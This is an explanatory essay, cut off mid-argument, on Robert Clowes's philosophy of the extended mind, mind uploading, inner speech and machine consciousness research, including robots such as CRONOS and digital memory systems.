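# Robert Clowes on machine consciousness, the extended mind and cognitive integration with AI

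## Who is Robert Clowes, and what connects his work on machines with his work on people?

Robert W. Clowes is a philosopher of mind and cognitive science at NOVA University Lisbon. He writes about machine consciousness, the research that models consciousness in artificial systems or tries to create it in them, and about how relying on phones, online services and AI affects human memory, agency and selfhood. Philosophers mostly treat these two subjects separately. He does much of this work with others, often the Lisbon philosophers Klaus Gärtner and Gloria Andrada or Paul Smart, who studies the web and the mind.

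According to Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese register of researchers' CVs, Clowes completed a degree in English and philosophy at Keele University in 1994 and a master's in applied informatics at Middlesex in 1996, with a thesis on artificial intelligence and music. He then went to Sussex, where he taught the philosophy of cognitive science, co-edited a 2007 journal issue on machine consciousness and in 2008 completed a doctorate, *Beyond Situated Action: A Neo-Vygotskian Theory of Thinking and Language Internalisation*. Lev Vygotsky was a Soviet psychologist who held that children first use words with other people and later use them to direct their own thinking. Clowes became a postdoctoral researcher at NOVA in 2010. His profile page at IFILNOVA, NOVA's philosophy institute, says that he now coordinates the Lisbon Mind, Cognition and Knowledge Group, and that in his spare time he acts, directs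 and writes music for the theatre. His most recent listed project, for 2024 and 2025, is on generative AI and human flourishing.

Clowes's doctorate already contains the idea that connects his work on machines with his work on people. Vygotsky thought that a word starts as a sound other people make and becomes part of how a child thinks. Clowes's later work is roughly about whether a notebook or a phone can become part of a person's thinking in the same way.

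### Otto's notebook

That later work starts from a fourteen-page paper by two philosophers, Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that things outside the skull can be part of what makes up a person's mental states and processes. (A note names the authors "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", so Chalmers was presumably the less convinced.)

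Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into slots. The player can turn a shape in imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. In 1994, David Kirsh and Paul Maglio reported that turning a shape through 90 degrees took about 1,000 milliseconds mentally and about 300 with the button. Players also pressed the button before they knew where a shape should go, to find out whether it would fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They assume that the implant's work would be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job and differs only in being outside the skull, but whether that matters is the point in dispute. This leads to their parity principle, which says that if some part of the world works as a process that we would readily call cognitive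 if it went on in the head, then it is part of the cognitive process.

This gets some processing out of the head. Beliefs need a further argument, and here the paper turns to Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. The argument runs:

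1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Most of anyone's beliefs are like that, stored and waiting.
2. Her stored information counts as a belief because of its role. It is there when she needs it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition it explains where she walks.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook has the same role in his life.
4. The bare fact that the entry lies outside his skin cannot be what disqualifies it, since that would assume the answer.
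5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

If Otto had a twin who was identical to him from the skin inwards but had written down 51st Street by mistake, the twin would have a different belief and walk to a different place.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but Inga could also lose access to her memories by getting drunk. Otto has to read his entry, but the Terminator in the film sees his memories displayed before his eyes, and they are still memories. Each reply shows that one difference doesn't disqualify Otto by itself. Whether all the differences together disqualify him is a harder question, and "The Extended Mind" mostly dismisses them as shallow.

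Clark and Chalmers count a notebook as part of its owner's mind only under certain conditions. Otto's qualifies because he seldom acts without consulting it where it would be relevant, can get at the information without difficulty, and automatically endorses what he finds. A fourth condition is that he consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, but they were unsure of this one because people may pick up beliefs subliminally. They thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Few people fit that description in 1998, but Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito (2021), in *The Mind-Technology Problem*, think it has since become ordinary, and call the extended mind "something of a banal reality".

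Reliance alone doesn't settle whether a tool is part of the mind, though. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa explain why in "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), which also reprints the original paper. They object that something can interact causally with a thought process without being part of it. A mathematician's pencil interacts closely with her reasoning, but nobody concludes that the pencil is doing sums. Otto's notebook may likewise cause and support his thinking, and even be indispensable to it, without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa add that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on paper means something only because people take it to.

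The standard reply, from Clark, is that coupling was only part of the argument. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it belongs to the thinking because of what it does in a larger system, and coupling lets a notebook do something similar. This seems to answer the charge of fallacy, but it leaves the argument dependent on step 3, and whether two things have "the same role" depends on how closely one looks. Human memory, unlike a notebook, blends and reconstructs what it stores. In a later chapter of the 2021 volume, Clowes and Gärtner acknowledge that the extended mind rests on a fairly coarse functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, regardless of what it is made of.

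A second wave of theorists, including John Sutton, stopped requiring artefacts to resemble what the brain does. They argue that artefacts matter because they do what brains do badly or cannot do. This view suits phones much better than parity does. But if the notebook need not resemble memory, parity is no longer a reason to call it part of the mind rather than a tool the person uses, so defenders need another reason.

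### The 4E views and the web

The same disagreement divides 4E cognition, a family of views that treat cognition as embodied, embedded, extended and enactive. Embedded theorists hold that people rely heavily on their surroundings to make thinking easier, but that the thinking itself happens in the organism. They would call a search engine a very good aid to thinking, while extended theorists allow that it could be part of the mind for the right user. Embodied theorists hold that the whole body shapes thinking, so the device matters as well as the content. Reading a page on a watch while running, for example, is a different cognitive activity from reading it at a desk. *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing* (Gärtner and Clowes, 2017) describes enactivism as the view that cognition is a dynamic interaction between an acting organism and an environment that the organism partly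 creates through its actions. Applied to the web, this means that users' searches and clicks help to produce the web they then encounter.

Smart, Clowes and Heersmink (2017), in *Minds Online*, brought views of this kind to web science, the interdisciplinary study of the web. Researchers in that field had studied the web's social, political and economic effects. Smart, Clowes and Heersmink argue that they should study its cognitive and epistemic effects too, especially because new devices are changing how far the online environment shapes what people think and do. Philosophy of mind is needed to interpret the data. For example, if people memorise fewer facts because they can look them up online, an embedded theorist can say that their memory has got worse, while an extended theorist can say that some of it has moved onto the web.

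In a companion chapter, *The Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* (2017), the same three use a slightly different list: embedded, embodied, extended, distributed and collective cognition. Distributed cognition spreads one process over several people and tools, as when strangers write an encyclopedia article together. Collective cognition concerns what groups can think or know as groups. The three call the internet a new "cognitive ecology", meaning the whole setting of tools, people and practices in which thinking takes place.

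Clowes does not fully endorse any of these "wide" perspectives. In *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (2018), lead author Marcin Miłkowski, Clowes and their colleagues argue that the perspectives are only partly relevant to the study of cognition. They think cognitive scientists have already moved on to explaining mechanisms, with parts inside the head and interactions outside it.

### The mind-technology problem

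The most ambitious statement of the programme is the opening chapter of the 2021 volume, where Clowes and colleagues present the "mind-technology problem" as the successor to the mind-body problem. The old problem goes back to Descartes, who took the mind to be a different substance from the body. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him in 1643 how the mind could then move the body, and found his answers unsatisfactory. In the new problem, Clowes and colleagues assume that minds are material and work by mechanisms of some sort, and consider defining the mental the difficult part. They ask what, if anything, is special about the mechanisms of human minds, how minds emerge from matter, and what distinguishes the intelligence of natural minds from that of artefacts. They also ask how people are to live with the apparently intelligent systems they build, a practical question that they say became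 pressing in the decade or so before they wrote, when assistants such as Siri and Alexa entered everyday life.

"Successor" may be too strong a word. The three authors remove the puzzle about interaction by assuming that the mind is material, and they offer no new argument that it is. They also admit that functionalism left consciousness unexplained, so the new problem still includes, largely unchanged, the part of the mind-body problem that troubles philosophers most today.

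The historical half of the chapter, its "deep history of mind design", draws on the historian Bruce Mazlish. Freud had listed three shocks to human self-importance, from Copernicus, Darwin and himself. Mazlish added the computer as a fourth. He argued that the same concepts explain brains and thinking machines, and that human minds are partly the product of a long history of making things. Clowes and colleagues build on both claims, arguing that stone axes, Bronze Age counting tokens and writing each opened up new ways of thinking, so using tools was "literally a process of mind design" even before AI.

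Clowes's two subjects correspond closely to these two theses. Modelling consciousness in a robot in order to understand it relies on the first, and asking what a phone does to memory relies on the second. A person can hold one thesis without the other. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, for example, thinks that computers have transformed how people conceive of themselves but left their cognitive abilities much as they were.

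The evidence for the deep history is stronger for reading than for the axes. For reading, Clowes and colleagues can point to neuroscientific studies of how literacy changes the brain, which count against the view that human cognition has not changed since the Stone Age. For the axes, they depend on the archaeologist Steven Mithen's interpretation of ancient stone tools, and they say "if Mithen is right". But even the evidence on literacy shows only that a technology changed people's brains, which Adams and Aizawa could accept without conceding that a book was ever part of anyone's mind.

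Responses have differed. *Humanity as a Constant vs. Humanity as a Value of a Variable* welcomes the new problem as a "legitimate metaphysical rival" to the old one. It goes further by arguing for a "Strong Mind-Technology Thesis", on which philosophy of mind and philosophy of technology are two ways of talking about the same thing. It bases this partly on a 2014 US Supreme Court case, *Riley v. California*, which it reads as finding that taking someone's phone violated the person and not merely their property. The actual ruling was narrower and generally requires police to get a warrant before searching the data on an arrested person's phone.

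Andrada and Carter (2025), in *Mind-Technology Problems for Know-How Anti-Intellectualism*, endorse the research programme but divide it into four mind-technology problems. They target the theory that knowing how to do something is having the ability to do it intentionally. (The rival theory says that it is knowing some fact.) Technology makes trouble for the ability theory. A driver who can cross the city only with her phone has the ability when the phone is charged and lacks it when the battery dies, so it is unclear whether she knows how to get across. Narrowing the problem in this way looks like progress, though it also raises a doubt about what the larger framework adds. *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities* (2025), a reply to Andrada and Carter, sets the framework aside at the start and discusses only abilities.

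### Uploading without a scanner

Another chapter in the volume, on mind uploading, takes the extended mind close to its limit. The usual proposal is to scan a brain in complete detail, turn the scan into a program, and run the program on a computer. Instantaneous destructive uploading does this all at once and destroys the brain, while in gradual destructive uploading a computer replaces the brain piece by piece. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider think that both are forms of suicide. They argue that if persons are enduring things, then like other things they cannot stop existing in one place and start again in another once a machine has finished processing the data. Gradual uploading doesn't avoid this problem, because each piece has to make the same jump.

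Clowes and Gärtner answer with slow continuous uploading, which needs no scan and destroys nothing. If Otto uses a smartphone instead of the notebook, and it meets the conditions, part of his mind is already digital without any transfer. Over the years, more of him comes to depend on such systems. They may store the memories he uses to tell his life story or help him keep to his plans. His skills can also depend on them, as an architect's depend on her design software. Because the change is gradual, it avoids the sudden jump that Corabi and Schneider object to.

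Clowes and Gärtner accept the original Otto case without defending it further, so their argument has all of its weaknesses. If the phone is only a tool, none of Otto is on the server. Even if it is more than a tool, he will still die. In the same volume, Schneider and Corabi reply that the conscious core of a person stays in the brain and dies with it. This objection is hard to dismiss because Clark and Chalmers had themselves allowed that experience might be determined internally, and Clark later said that consciousness probably does not extend. Clowes and Gärtner therefore draw on Daniel Dennett and Thomas Metzinger, who in different ways deny that there is any such core. That position is respectable but much more controversial than any claim about notebooks, and the case for survival now depends on it.

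Clowes and Gärtner do not claim to have settled the question. Their closing example is Theseia, a woman who has relied on digital systems all her life. By her old age, her software fulfils many of her commitments and reminds her to send her Christmas messages. Her body dies and the software carries on, which raises the question of whether she has survived. They point out that a caterpillar dissolves almost entirely inside the chrysalis, yet people count the butterfly as the same individual. The comparison helps them less than they suggest, because the caterpillar's own matter goes into the butterfly, continuously and in one place, whereas nothing of Theseia's brain goes into the software.

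## What would a machine need in order to be conscious?

Whether anything of Theseia survives in her software depends partly on whether software can be conscious at all. Clowes worked on that question before he wrote about phones. In April 2005 he, Ron Chrisley and Steve Torrance ran a two-day symposium on machine consciousness at the University of Hertfordshire. Their survey of the field, *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, opens AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), ahead of thirteen further papers. (AISB is a British society for AI research.)

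The three distinguish "weak" machine consciousness, which models conscious states, from "strong" machine consciousness, which tries to build a system that has experiences. Few people object to the weak kind, since a model of consciousness doesn't have to be conscious, just as a computer model of a hurricane doesn't have to be wet. Some philosophers object to the strong kind because they think no physical account of consciousness can succeed, and others because they define consciousness so biologically that nothing made of metal and silicon could have it.

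Chrisley and colleagues answer both with what they call an "engineering" approach. On this approach, researchers succeed if they build a system that does the kinds of things that require consciousness when a human does them. They list many candidate features, including autonomy, emotion, attention, the ability to imagine and plan, and the system's belief that it is conscious.

This gives engineers something to aim at, but it doesn't establish that the result would be conscious. A pocket calculator can multiply two large numbers without the conscious attention that people need to do it. Chrisley and colleagues accept that doubts might remain about whether the resulting system was "really" conscious, but they hope that these doubts will fade. They rely on *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003), in which Sloman and Chrisley say they think that the word "consciousness" has no well-defined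 meaning yet and that building machines will help to refine it. At present, a zombie, a being that works exactly as a person does but has no experience, seems possible. After designing and living with the right machines, people might come to see that nothing with their architecture could lack awareness.

People might develop a better concept of consciousness, but they might also just get used to the machines. The survey reports that Nomura and colleagues, one group at the symposium, were willing to count any system that naive users take to have the characteristics of a conscious agent. By that standard even Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, partly qualifies. If the concept changes only because people are familiar with the machines, the change is not evidence about what the machines are like. Sloman and Chrisley therefore need some way to tell whether a new concept of consciousness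 is better or just more comfortable.

The difficulty of telling whether a machine is conscious also matters morally. Thomas Metzinger had warned in 2003 that conscious creatures can suffer greatly, so perhaps nobody should start making artificial ones. Chrisley and colleagues call this "rather overzealous" and reply that children will probably suffer too, which doesn't make it wrong to have them. The comparison is weak, and they partly concede this by adding that artificial minds may differ from human children in profound and unpredictable ways. Parents know roughly what a human life is like and can usually tell when a baby is in pain, but a researcher who relies on the engineering criterion doesn't know what a robot's life is like or whether it is in pain. In one of the symposium papers, David Gamez proposed a scale that ranks machines by how likely they are to be conscious, but it measures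 similarity to humans, so it would be least reliable for the unfamiliar minds that cause the worry.

### Robots that imagine

Much of the work at the symposium shared an idea that the survey calls the imagination approach. Suppose a robot can predict what its sensors will register if it makes a given movement. It selects a movement and predicts the result from its present input. It then treats that prediction as its present input, selects another movement and predicts again. By repeating this, it can rehearse a whole route without moving.

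Chrisley had proposed a version of this idea in 1990. Predictions about raw sensor readings are of limited use, however, so Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke had their robot sort its experience into a few broad categories, imagine in those categories, and convert the results back into expected sensations and movements. A robot with only three categories imagined a space quite unlike the one a person would perceive, but it matched the space the robot itself perceived, so the robot was imagining well by its own standards.

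Chrisley and colleagues admit that it is "hard to say exactly" why any of this should make a robot conscious. The best answer they find is that consciousness consists in having an inner world, and that a robot has something like one if some of its states have the same format as its perceptions but are about what it merely expects. This distinguishes the robot from a satnav, which also compares routes but doesn't represent them as anything it might see. It is less clear why states that share a format with perception should involve experience, since nobody has shown that the robot's perceptions do.

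The most ambitious robot of this type is CRONOS, which is functionally similar to a human. Owen Holland, whose team built it, explains the approach in *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007), part of the special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that Clowes, Torrance and Chrisley introduced in *Machine Consciousness* (2007). Holland starts from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in the 1940s that an organism could behave intelligently if it carried in its head "a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions". Holland splits this into a model of the world and a model of the agent, and the agent tries out actions by letting the two interact. His team built CRONOS to work in this way. Holland also draws on Metzinger's idea that a system may use a model of itself without recognising it as a model, and suggests that such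 a self-model might be a useful analogue of a conscious entity.

*Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008) describes a related chapter by Holland and two co-authors that goes further. The robot CRONOS has a simulated counterpart, SIMNOS, which uses software designed for computer games to represent both the robot and its surroundings. The simulated robot interacts with the simulated world and takes it for the real one. Holland and his co-authors suggest that consciousness is simply an emergent property of such self-representations. They do not think CRONOS is conscious yet.

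Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher and logician, took the opposite side in the 2007 issue. He imagined being offered a billion dollars to build a robot with subjective experience, and argued that an honest researcher would have to decline. Aleksander and colleagues mention his earlier argument that nobody can express in rigorous, third-person terms what it is like to taste dark chocolate ice cream. If he is right, engineers have no specification to work from. This is a serious objection to treating CRONOS as a conscious machine, but it has little bearing on using CRONOS as a model of how people represent themselves.

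Nine researchers, including Clowes and Bringsjord, wrote the 2008 review without signing their individual parts. It is often more critical of the field than its friendly tone suggests. The designer of Cicerobot, a robot museum guide, says it has a "conscious perception loop", but one reviewer can't see why the diagram shows anything more than a perception loop.

### Words turned inwards

Clowes's own paper in the 2007 issue was about inner speech, or silent talk to oneself. In it, he responds to the AI researcher Luc Steels, who had been trying to get populations of robots to develop a language. The robots agreed on words fairly easily but had trouble with grammar. Steels (2003) explains in *Language Re-Entrance and the 'Inner Voice'* that the breakthrough came when a speaker could run its own sentences through the system it used to understand others.

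Steels thinks the inner voice began as a loop from speech production back to speech understanding. Suppose a robot has no grammar and produces the words "push red block green block". If the listener has seen a red block push a green one and a green one push a red one, the sentence is ambiguous. The robot finds both readings when it interprets its own sentence, so it adds a marker to show which block did the pushing. Steels leaves open whether any robot built this way would have first-person experience.

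Clowes (2007), in *A self-regulation model of inner speech and its role in the organisation*, argues that inner speech regulates what people do and what they attend to, and doesn't just check sentences. Someone assembling a wardrobe might mutter "long screws first" to guide their next step, not to test the phrase's grammar. Because attention strongly affects what a person experiences, Clowes thinks inner speech helps explain how human consciousness develops and what it feels like.

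The contrast with Steels is a little overdrawn. Steels also says that people can use the loop to rehearse conversations, criticise their own ideas and build a sense of self. But he treats these as later uses of a mechanism that language needed anyway, and leaves them out of his simulations, while Clowes sees them as the main thing to explain. Clowes makes a related criticism in *Semiotic symbols and the missing theory of thinking* (2007), where he argues that theories of the kind Steels inspired cannot explain what symbols do in cognition, and again draws on Vygotsky to explain how symbols move from communication into thought.

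Vygotsky held that between obeying other people's words and thinking silently, children go through a stage of talking aloud to themselves. Clowes had already tried to model part of this development in a 2005 paper with Morse, *Scaffolding Cognition with Words*, which described simulated agents that move a small viewing window over a screen of geometric shapes. At the start of each game the agent receives a command to carry a shape to the top, bottom, left or right, which is repeated from time to time. A neural network with 50 inputs and 14 outputs controls the agent. Nine of the outputs are actions, such as "grab" or "left", and the other five are words.

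Clowes and Morse evolved these networks over many generations with a genetic algorithm. They multiplied an agent's scores in the four games to get its fitness, so an agent that never managed to move a shape left scored zero overall, however good it was at the rest. They compared three designs:

| Design | What happens to the agent's own words |
|---|---|
| Switchable loop | They enter the inputs that receive commands, but the agent can turn this off |
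| Permanent loop | They always enter the inputs that receive commands |
| Control | They never enter those inputs |

Agents with either loop reached high fitness in far fewer generations than the control agents. They typically did well in at least three of the games and often in all four, which the control agents could not do reliably. To test whether the loop helped simply by giving the network more memory, Clowes and Morse also ran the control with five extra output units and matching inputs, but it improved only slightly. Agents with the switch mostly kept the loop off in early generations and on in later ones. Clowes and Morse suppose that an agent's own words are noise until it responds properly to the commands, after which it can use its words to cue itself.

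The control is better than it first looks, because those agents also received their own outputs, including words, at the next step through a separate set of inputs. They lacked only words arriving through the command inputs, so the advantage probably came from reusing whatever the network had evolved for following commands, which is a simple version of Vygotsky's idea. A more mundane explanation also fits. The commands came only intermittently, and an agent that repeated "left" to itself could keep the command active, much as people repeat a phone number until they have dialled it. Clowes and Morse report neither the number of runs nor a statistical test, and evolution over generations is a poor model of a child's learning. The agents were not meant to be conscious, so the simulation supports the claim that self-directed words can organise activity but is not evidence for or against the claim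 about experience.

The evidence from people is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) cites Clowes for the view that inner speech is a tool for directing one's own attention. It reports evidence that inner speech helps with planning, switching between tasks and resisting impulses, but is not essential to them, and notes that at least one philosopher questions Vygotsky's evidence for his developmental account. If people can plan without inner speech, they can presumably be conscious without it too, and babies probably are. Clowes's paper is most defensible as an account of how language shapes human consciousness.

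### How much of the mind is in the body?

Although Clowes's theory of consciousness is built on the voice in the head, he and his Sussex colleagues thought that bodies mattered a great deal. Part of their case in the 2005 survey is that perceiving is a way of exploring. On one enactivist view they discuss, seeing consists in mastering how sensations change as one moves, so a robot would need that mastery and would have to use it in its reasoning. They add that a sense of self may have to develop through movement. Iizuka and Ikegami had simulated an agent that came to distinguish sensing from moving by interacting with its environment, without a designer fixing the distinction beforehand.

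Strict enactivism fits badly with the imagination approach, though. A robot rehearsing a route it isn't taking seems to need internal states that represent the route, but radical enactivists say basic cognition involves no such representations. In later papers, Clowes and his co-authors mostly try to keep the emphasis on action without giving up representation.

Clowes and Chrisley discussed the comparison between consciousness and virtual reality in "Virtualist Representation" (2012). Some people use the comparison to suggest that experience is an internal show, which a person watches passively instead of perceiving the world. Clowes and Chrisley regard this as an extreme form of representationalism. Others keep the comparison but drop representation altogether. As their title suggests, Clowes and Chrisley look for a position between these views. In "Representation Redux" (2016), Clowes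 and Dina Mendonça thought that representation still had a useful role in embodied and situated theories of mind.

Gärtner and Clowes made the same sort of argument in their 2017 paper on radical enactivism. They criticize the proposal to remove representations from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. They argue that this change adds nothing of value to the theory, and they doubt that radical enactivism is as revolutionary as its supporters think. So Clowes agrees with enactivists that minds depend on active engagement with the world, but he rejects the inference that minds can do without representations.

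In "The Pre-reflective Situational Self" (2018), Clowes and Gärtner propose that the self depends on how a person inhabits a social world. This is a richer self than the minimal one described by many phenomenologists, philosophers who study the structure of experience. These phenomenologists hold that every experience has a quality of "mineness", and that this amounts to a minimal self. Clowes and Gärtner argue that mineness is too thin a notion for the purposes people want it to serve, particularly explaining mental illness.

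John Taylor, whose work the 2008 review covers, proposed that a system could get its sense of ownership from a component that predicts what the system is about to attend to. The reviewer points out that people also experience surprises as their own. If Clowes and Gärtner are right, no single component an engineer builds could be enough, because a robot would also need something like a place among other people.

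### No body, or a living one

Functionalists think these requirements are too strict. For Sloman and Chrisley, "consciousness" refers to aspects of information processing, which researchers can study by building virtual machines, systems defined by their organisation rather than their hardware. A body would then matter for what it contributes to the processing, and a simulated body might contribute just as much. Chrisley holds this view and also worked with Clowes on embodiment, so functionalism and an emphasis on embodiment are compatible up to a point. They differ on whether a system could have the right organisation without any body, real or simulated.

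Aleksander and colleagues recount a thought experiment by Peter Farleigh that is awkward for functionalism. Suppose someone cuts the link between a pain receptor in a finger and its nerve, and installs a device that stimulates the nerve at exactly the usual times. Trapping the finger in a door still hurts, although the device now causes the pain. If every connection in the brain were replaced in this way, each neuron would fire exactly when it normally does, but no neuron would make any other fire. Functionalists must either say that the experience remains, and give up the idea that causal organisation matters, or say that it vanishes, and explain why the first replacement did not remove the pain. They can reply that one broken link leaves nearly all of the organisation in place, but they should then explain how much of it can be broken before the experience vanishes.

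Enactivists object from the other direction. Torrance, in *Thin Phenomenality and Machine Consciousness* (2005), complains that both sides in the usual debate treat experience like the shine on a patent leather shoe, a surface we can imagine peeling away. That makes zombies easy to imagine and leads engineers to dismiss experience or set it aside. Torrance prefers a "thick" conception, in which experience is inseparable from living as an embodied creature. He draws on the theory of autopoiesis, which holds that an organism continually remakes itself and maintains its own boundary, and so has purposes of its own. He says it is an open question whether anything non-biological could do this.

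Others propose stricter requirements. Tom Ziemke argues that robots differ in kind from organisms because they don't produce their own parts. Susan Stuart, in *Conscious machines*, requires a nervous system and a "richly affective musculature". The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it.

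The appeal to life has some force, because an organism can die and therefore has something at stake in what it does. But an organism can have something at stake without feeling it, as a plant presumably does. Torrance expects zombie arguments to become less persuasive once people adopt the thick conception. Perhaps they would, but if that conception simply includes a living body, it settles the question by definition. John Searle's position avoids this problem. In remarks that Closer To Truth quotes, he compares a conscious machine to an artificial heart, saying it would not need neurons but would need whatever causal powers in the brain are sufficient for consciousness. Nobody yet knows what those are. The 2005 survey leans against the life requirement, which it describes as "contentious", and includes a body among its requirements, though not necessarily a living one.

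Clowes does not seem to have published a verdict on whether language models are conscious, and no title on his PhilPeople profile addresses the question. His work on inner speech suggests he would find it hard to answer. A language model takes each word it produces as input for the next, a loop rather like the one Steels described. When it writes out its reasoning before answering, its words also steer what it does, which is closer to Clowes's own model. But in Clowes's account, words reorganise the activity of a creature that already perceives and acts. A language model learns from words first, and may have little other activity for them to regulate.

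## When does something outside the brain, or outside an AI model, become part of a mind?

A phone is a harder case than the words in Vygotsky's theory because it never moves inside its user. Clowes discussed this case in two single-author papers. *The Cognitive Integration of E-Memory* (Clowes, 2013) discusses e-memory, meaning digital systems that record, store and retrieve traces of a person's life and so add to or replace biological memory. *Thinking in the Cloud* (Clowes, 2014) extends the discussion to the online services that these systems now depend on.

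A technology can by degrees become a fluent, relied-on part of someone's thinking, a process Clowes calls cognitive incorporation. Embedded theorists can accept this as readily as extended theorists do. Both papers treat it as a separate question whether the technology then counts as part of the person's mind.

### Four factors

Clowes thinks that four features set e-memory apart from older aids such as diaries. The first is totality, which means that digital devices can record far more of a life than anyone could write down, and that recording has become the default. The second is practical incorporability, or how readily people can work a technology into their thinking, which depends on how available and easy to use it is. The third is autonomy, which means that the system sorts, labels and re-presents the records it keeps, often in ways the user can't see. The fourth is entanglement, which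 means that the records track dealings between people, so what one person sees depends partly on what others have done.

Otto's notebook and a cloud photo archive differ on all four:

| Factor | Otto's notebook | Cloud photo archive |
|---|---|---|
| Totality | Holds what Otto chose to write down | Holds almost every picture the phone has taken, often with the time and place |
| Practical incorporability | Always with him, but he has to find the page | Always with the user, and a search takes a moment |
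| Autonomy | Stays as he left it | Software labels and ranks the pictures, and the company can change how |
| Entanglement | Otto is the only author | Other people's tags and shares affect what appears |

The first two factors make people likely to rely on the archive more and more. Clowes draws on Clark's principle that people tend to solve a problem with whatever mix of brain and surroundings gives an acceptable result for the least effort. Someone who can find last summer's restaurant faster by searching her photos than by trying to remember it will search, and she will get quicker with practice. Some evidence suggests that people make this choice sensibly. In a 2008 experiment that Clowes describes, Kalnikaite and Whittaker asked people to remember details of stories, either unaided or with paper or digital notes. People relied on the notes more when they were unsure of their own memory.

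Autonomy and entanglement make it doubtful that the archive is part of the user's mind, however much she relies on it. They undermine two of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, trust and past endorsement. If the company changes its software, the archive may start showing her a different selection of her past, a change she never agreed to and may not notice. Clowes says that from her point of view this looks very much like memory tampering, even if nobody intended it. He also imagines a brain implant that suggests cheap places for lunch, where about one suggestion in ten is an unmarked advertisement. A person might well keep using it but would be unlikely to regard it as part of herself.

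The trust condition has an odd consequence, which Clowes calls the paradox of credulity. If a source becomes part of someone's mind partly because she trusts it, then a gullible person has a bigger mind than a sceptical one. Clowes suggests the source may also have to deserve the trust. This seems right, but it means whether the archive is part of her mind depends on the conduct of a company she knows little about. In 2013 he thought the question was "rather finely balanced" and did not answer it.

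### Who controls the record?

*Thinking in the Cloud* adds a condition. Halpin and colleagues, including Clark, had imagined Otto and Inga finding their way to the museum with an online map that any user can edit. When Inga notices that the entrance has moved and corrects the map, Otto's copy changes too. Halpin and colleagues suggested that the two now share a changing cognitive state.

Clowes disagrees. The original Otto decided what went into his notebook, and he could probably have spotted an entry in someone else's handwriting. The Otto who uses the map is more or less an onlooker. This would be true even if he had customized the map and used it every day, so Clowes thinks it isn't enough to require, as the philosopher Kim Sterelny does, that tool and user have adapted to each other. He adds "epistemic possession", meaning the user must be able to inspect, police and revise the resource,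 at least minimally.

By this standard, the pictures in the photo archive are better candidates for being part of the user's mind than the selections the software makes from them. She can delete a picture or correct a wrong label, but she cannot inspect the software that decides which pictures to show her.

Clowes thinks two real people already meet all the conditions. Deacon Patrick Jones has severe amnesia after a brain injury and keeps his notes in software that he can reach from his phone or computer. When the writer Gary Marcus emailed him, Jones did not know who Marcus was, so he searched for the name and found his own record of why they were in touch. He also uses the notes to check how he reached earlier decisions. Gordon Bell, a Microsoft researcher, tried to record everything he saw, heard and read in a system called MyLifeBits. Clowes argues that both men make more sense as agents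 if we include their systems.

Jones is the more convincing example. Bell meets the new condition largely because he and his team built the software, and hardly anyone else has built the software they use. Biological memory is another problem for the condition, since people can't inspect how their own memories work, and those memories also change without notice. Clowes replies that we usually have some sense of why we believe what we do and can often revise those beliefs. He admits, though, that he can't say exactly how open to inspection a resource must be. A strict standard would exclude much of the brain, while a loose one may admit the photo archive.

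### A camera for lost memories

Bell's equipment included the SenseCam, a camera that hangs from the neck and takes a picture every few seconds. Berry and colleagues tried it in 2007 with a patient, Mrs B, whose memory was badly impaired by limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. According to Clowes, she used the camera to record notable events and went through the pictures with her husband at the end of the day. She later remembered the events significantly better than when she kept a written diary.

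Berry and colleagues described their study of a single patient as a preliminary report. Mrs B also talked the pictures over with her husband, so the camera alone can't explain what she remembered. Even if it could, her case would fit the embedded view at least as well as the extended one, because the pictures helped her own brain to remember, much as revision helps a student. Jones, by contrast, leaves the information in the software and looks it up.

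In a 2010 study, Kalnikaite and colleagues asked people to recall a day some weeks earlier with the help of either SenseCam pictures or a map of where they had been. Those who saw the pictures tended to say that they remembered the day, while those who saw the map were more likely to say that they "knew" or "guessed" what had happened. The participants also tended to describe the technology as a prompt for memory, whereas Jones describes his as part of his mind. Clowes notes that the participants' way of talking favours the embedded view, but it is unclear how much a user's own impression should count.

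### Does the tool have to disappear from view?

Several philosophers think the user's experience is important in deciding whether a tool is part of the mind. They start from Martin Heidegger's example of a skilled carpenter, who attends to the table she is making and hardly notices the hammer. A tool that drops out of awareness in skilled use has phenomenal transparency. Clark used this idea to answer the objection that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only after looking. Clark replied that Otto consults the notebook without thinking about it, just as Inga consults her memory. Michael Wheeler later presented transparency as a requirement, so a tool that the user notices is not part of the mind.

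Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, reject the requirement. One of their arguments runs roughly as follows:

1. Extended and embedded theorists disagree about whether a tool is a component of the mechanism that does the thinking or only something that affects the mechanism from outside.
2. Scientists draw the same distinction for every kind of mechanism, including those that explain stars and societies.
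3. In those cases it would make no sense to ask whether a component is transparent to anyone.
4. So transparency can't be what makes something a component, and there is no reason to demand it of notebooks.

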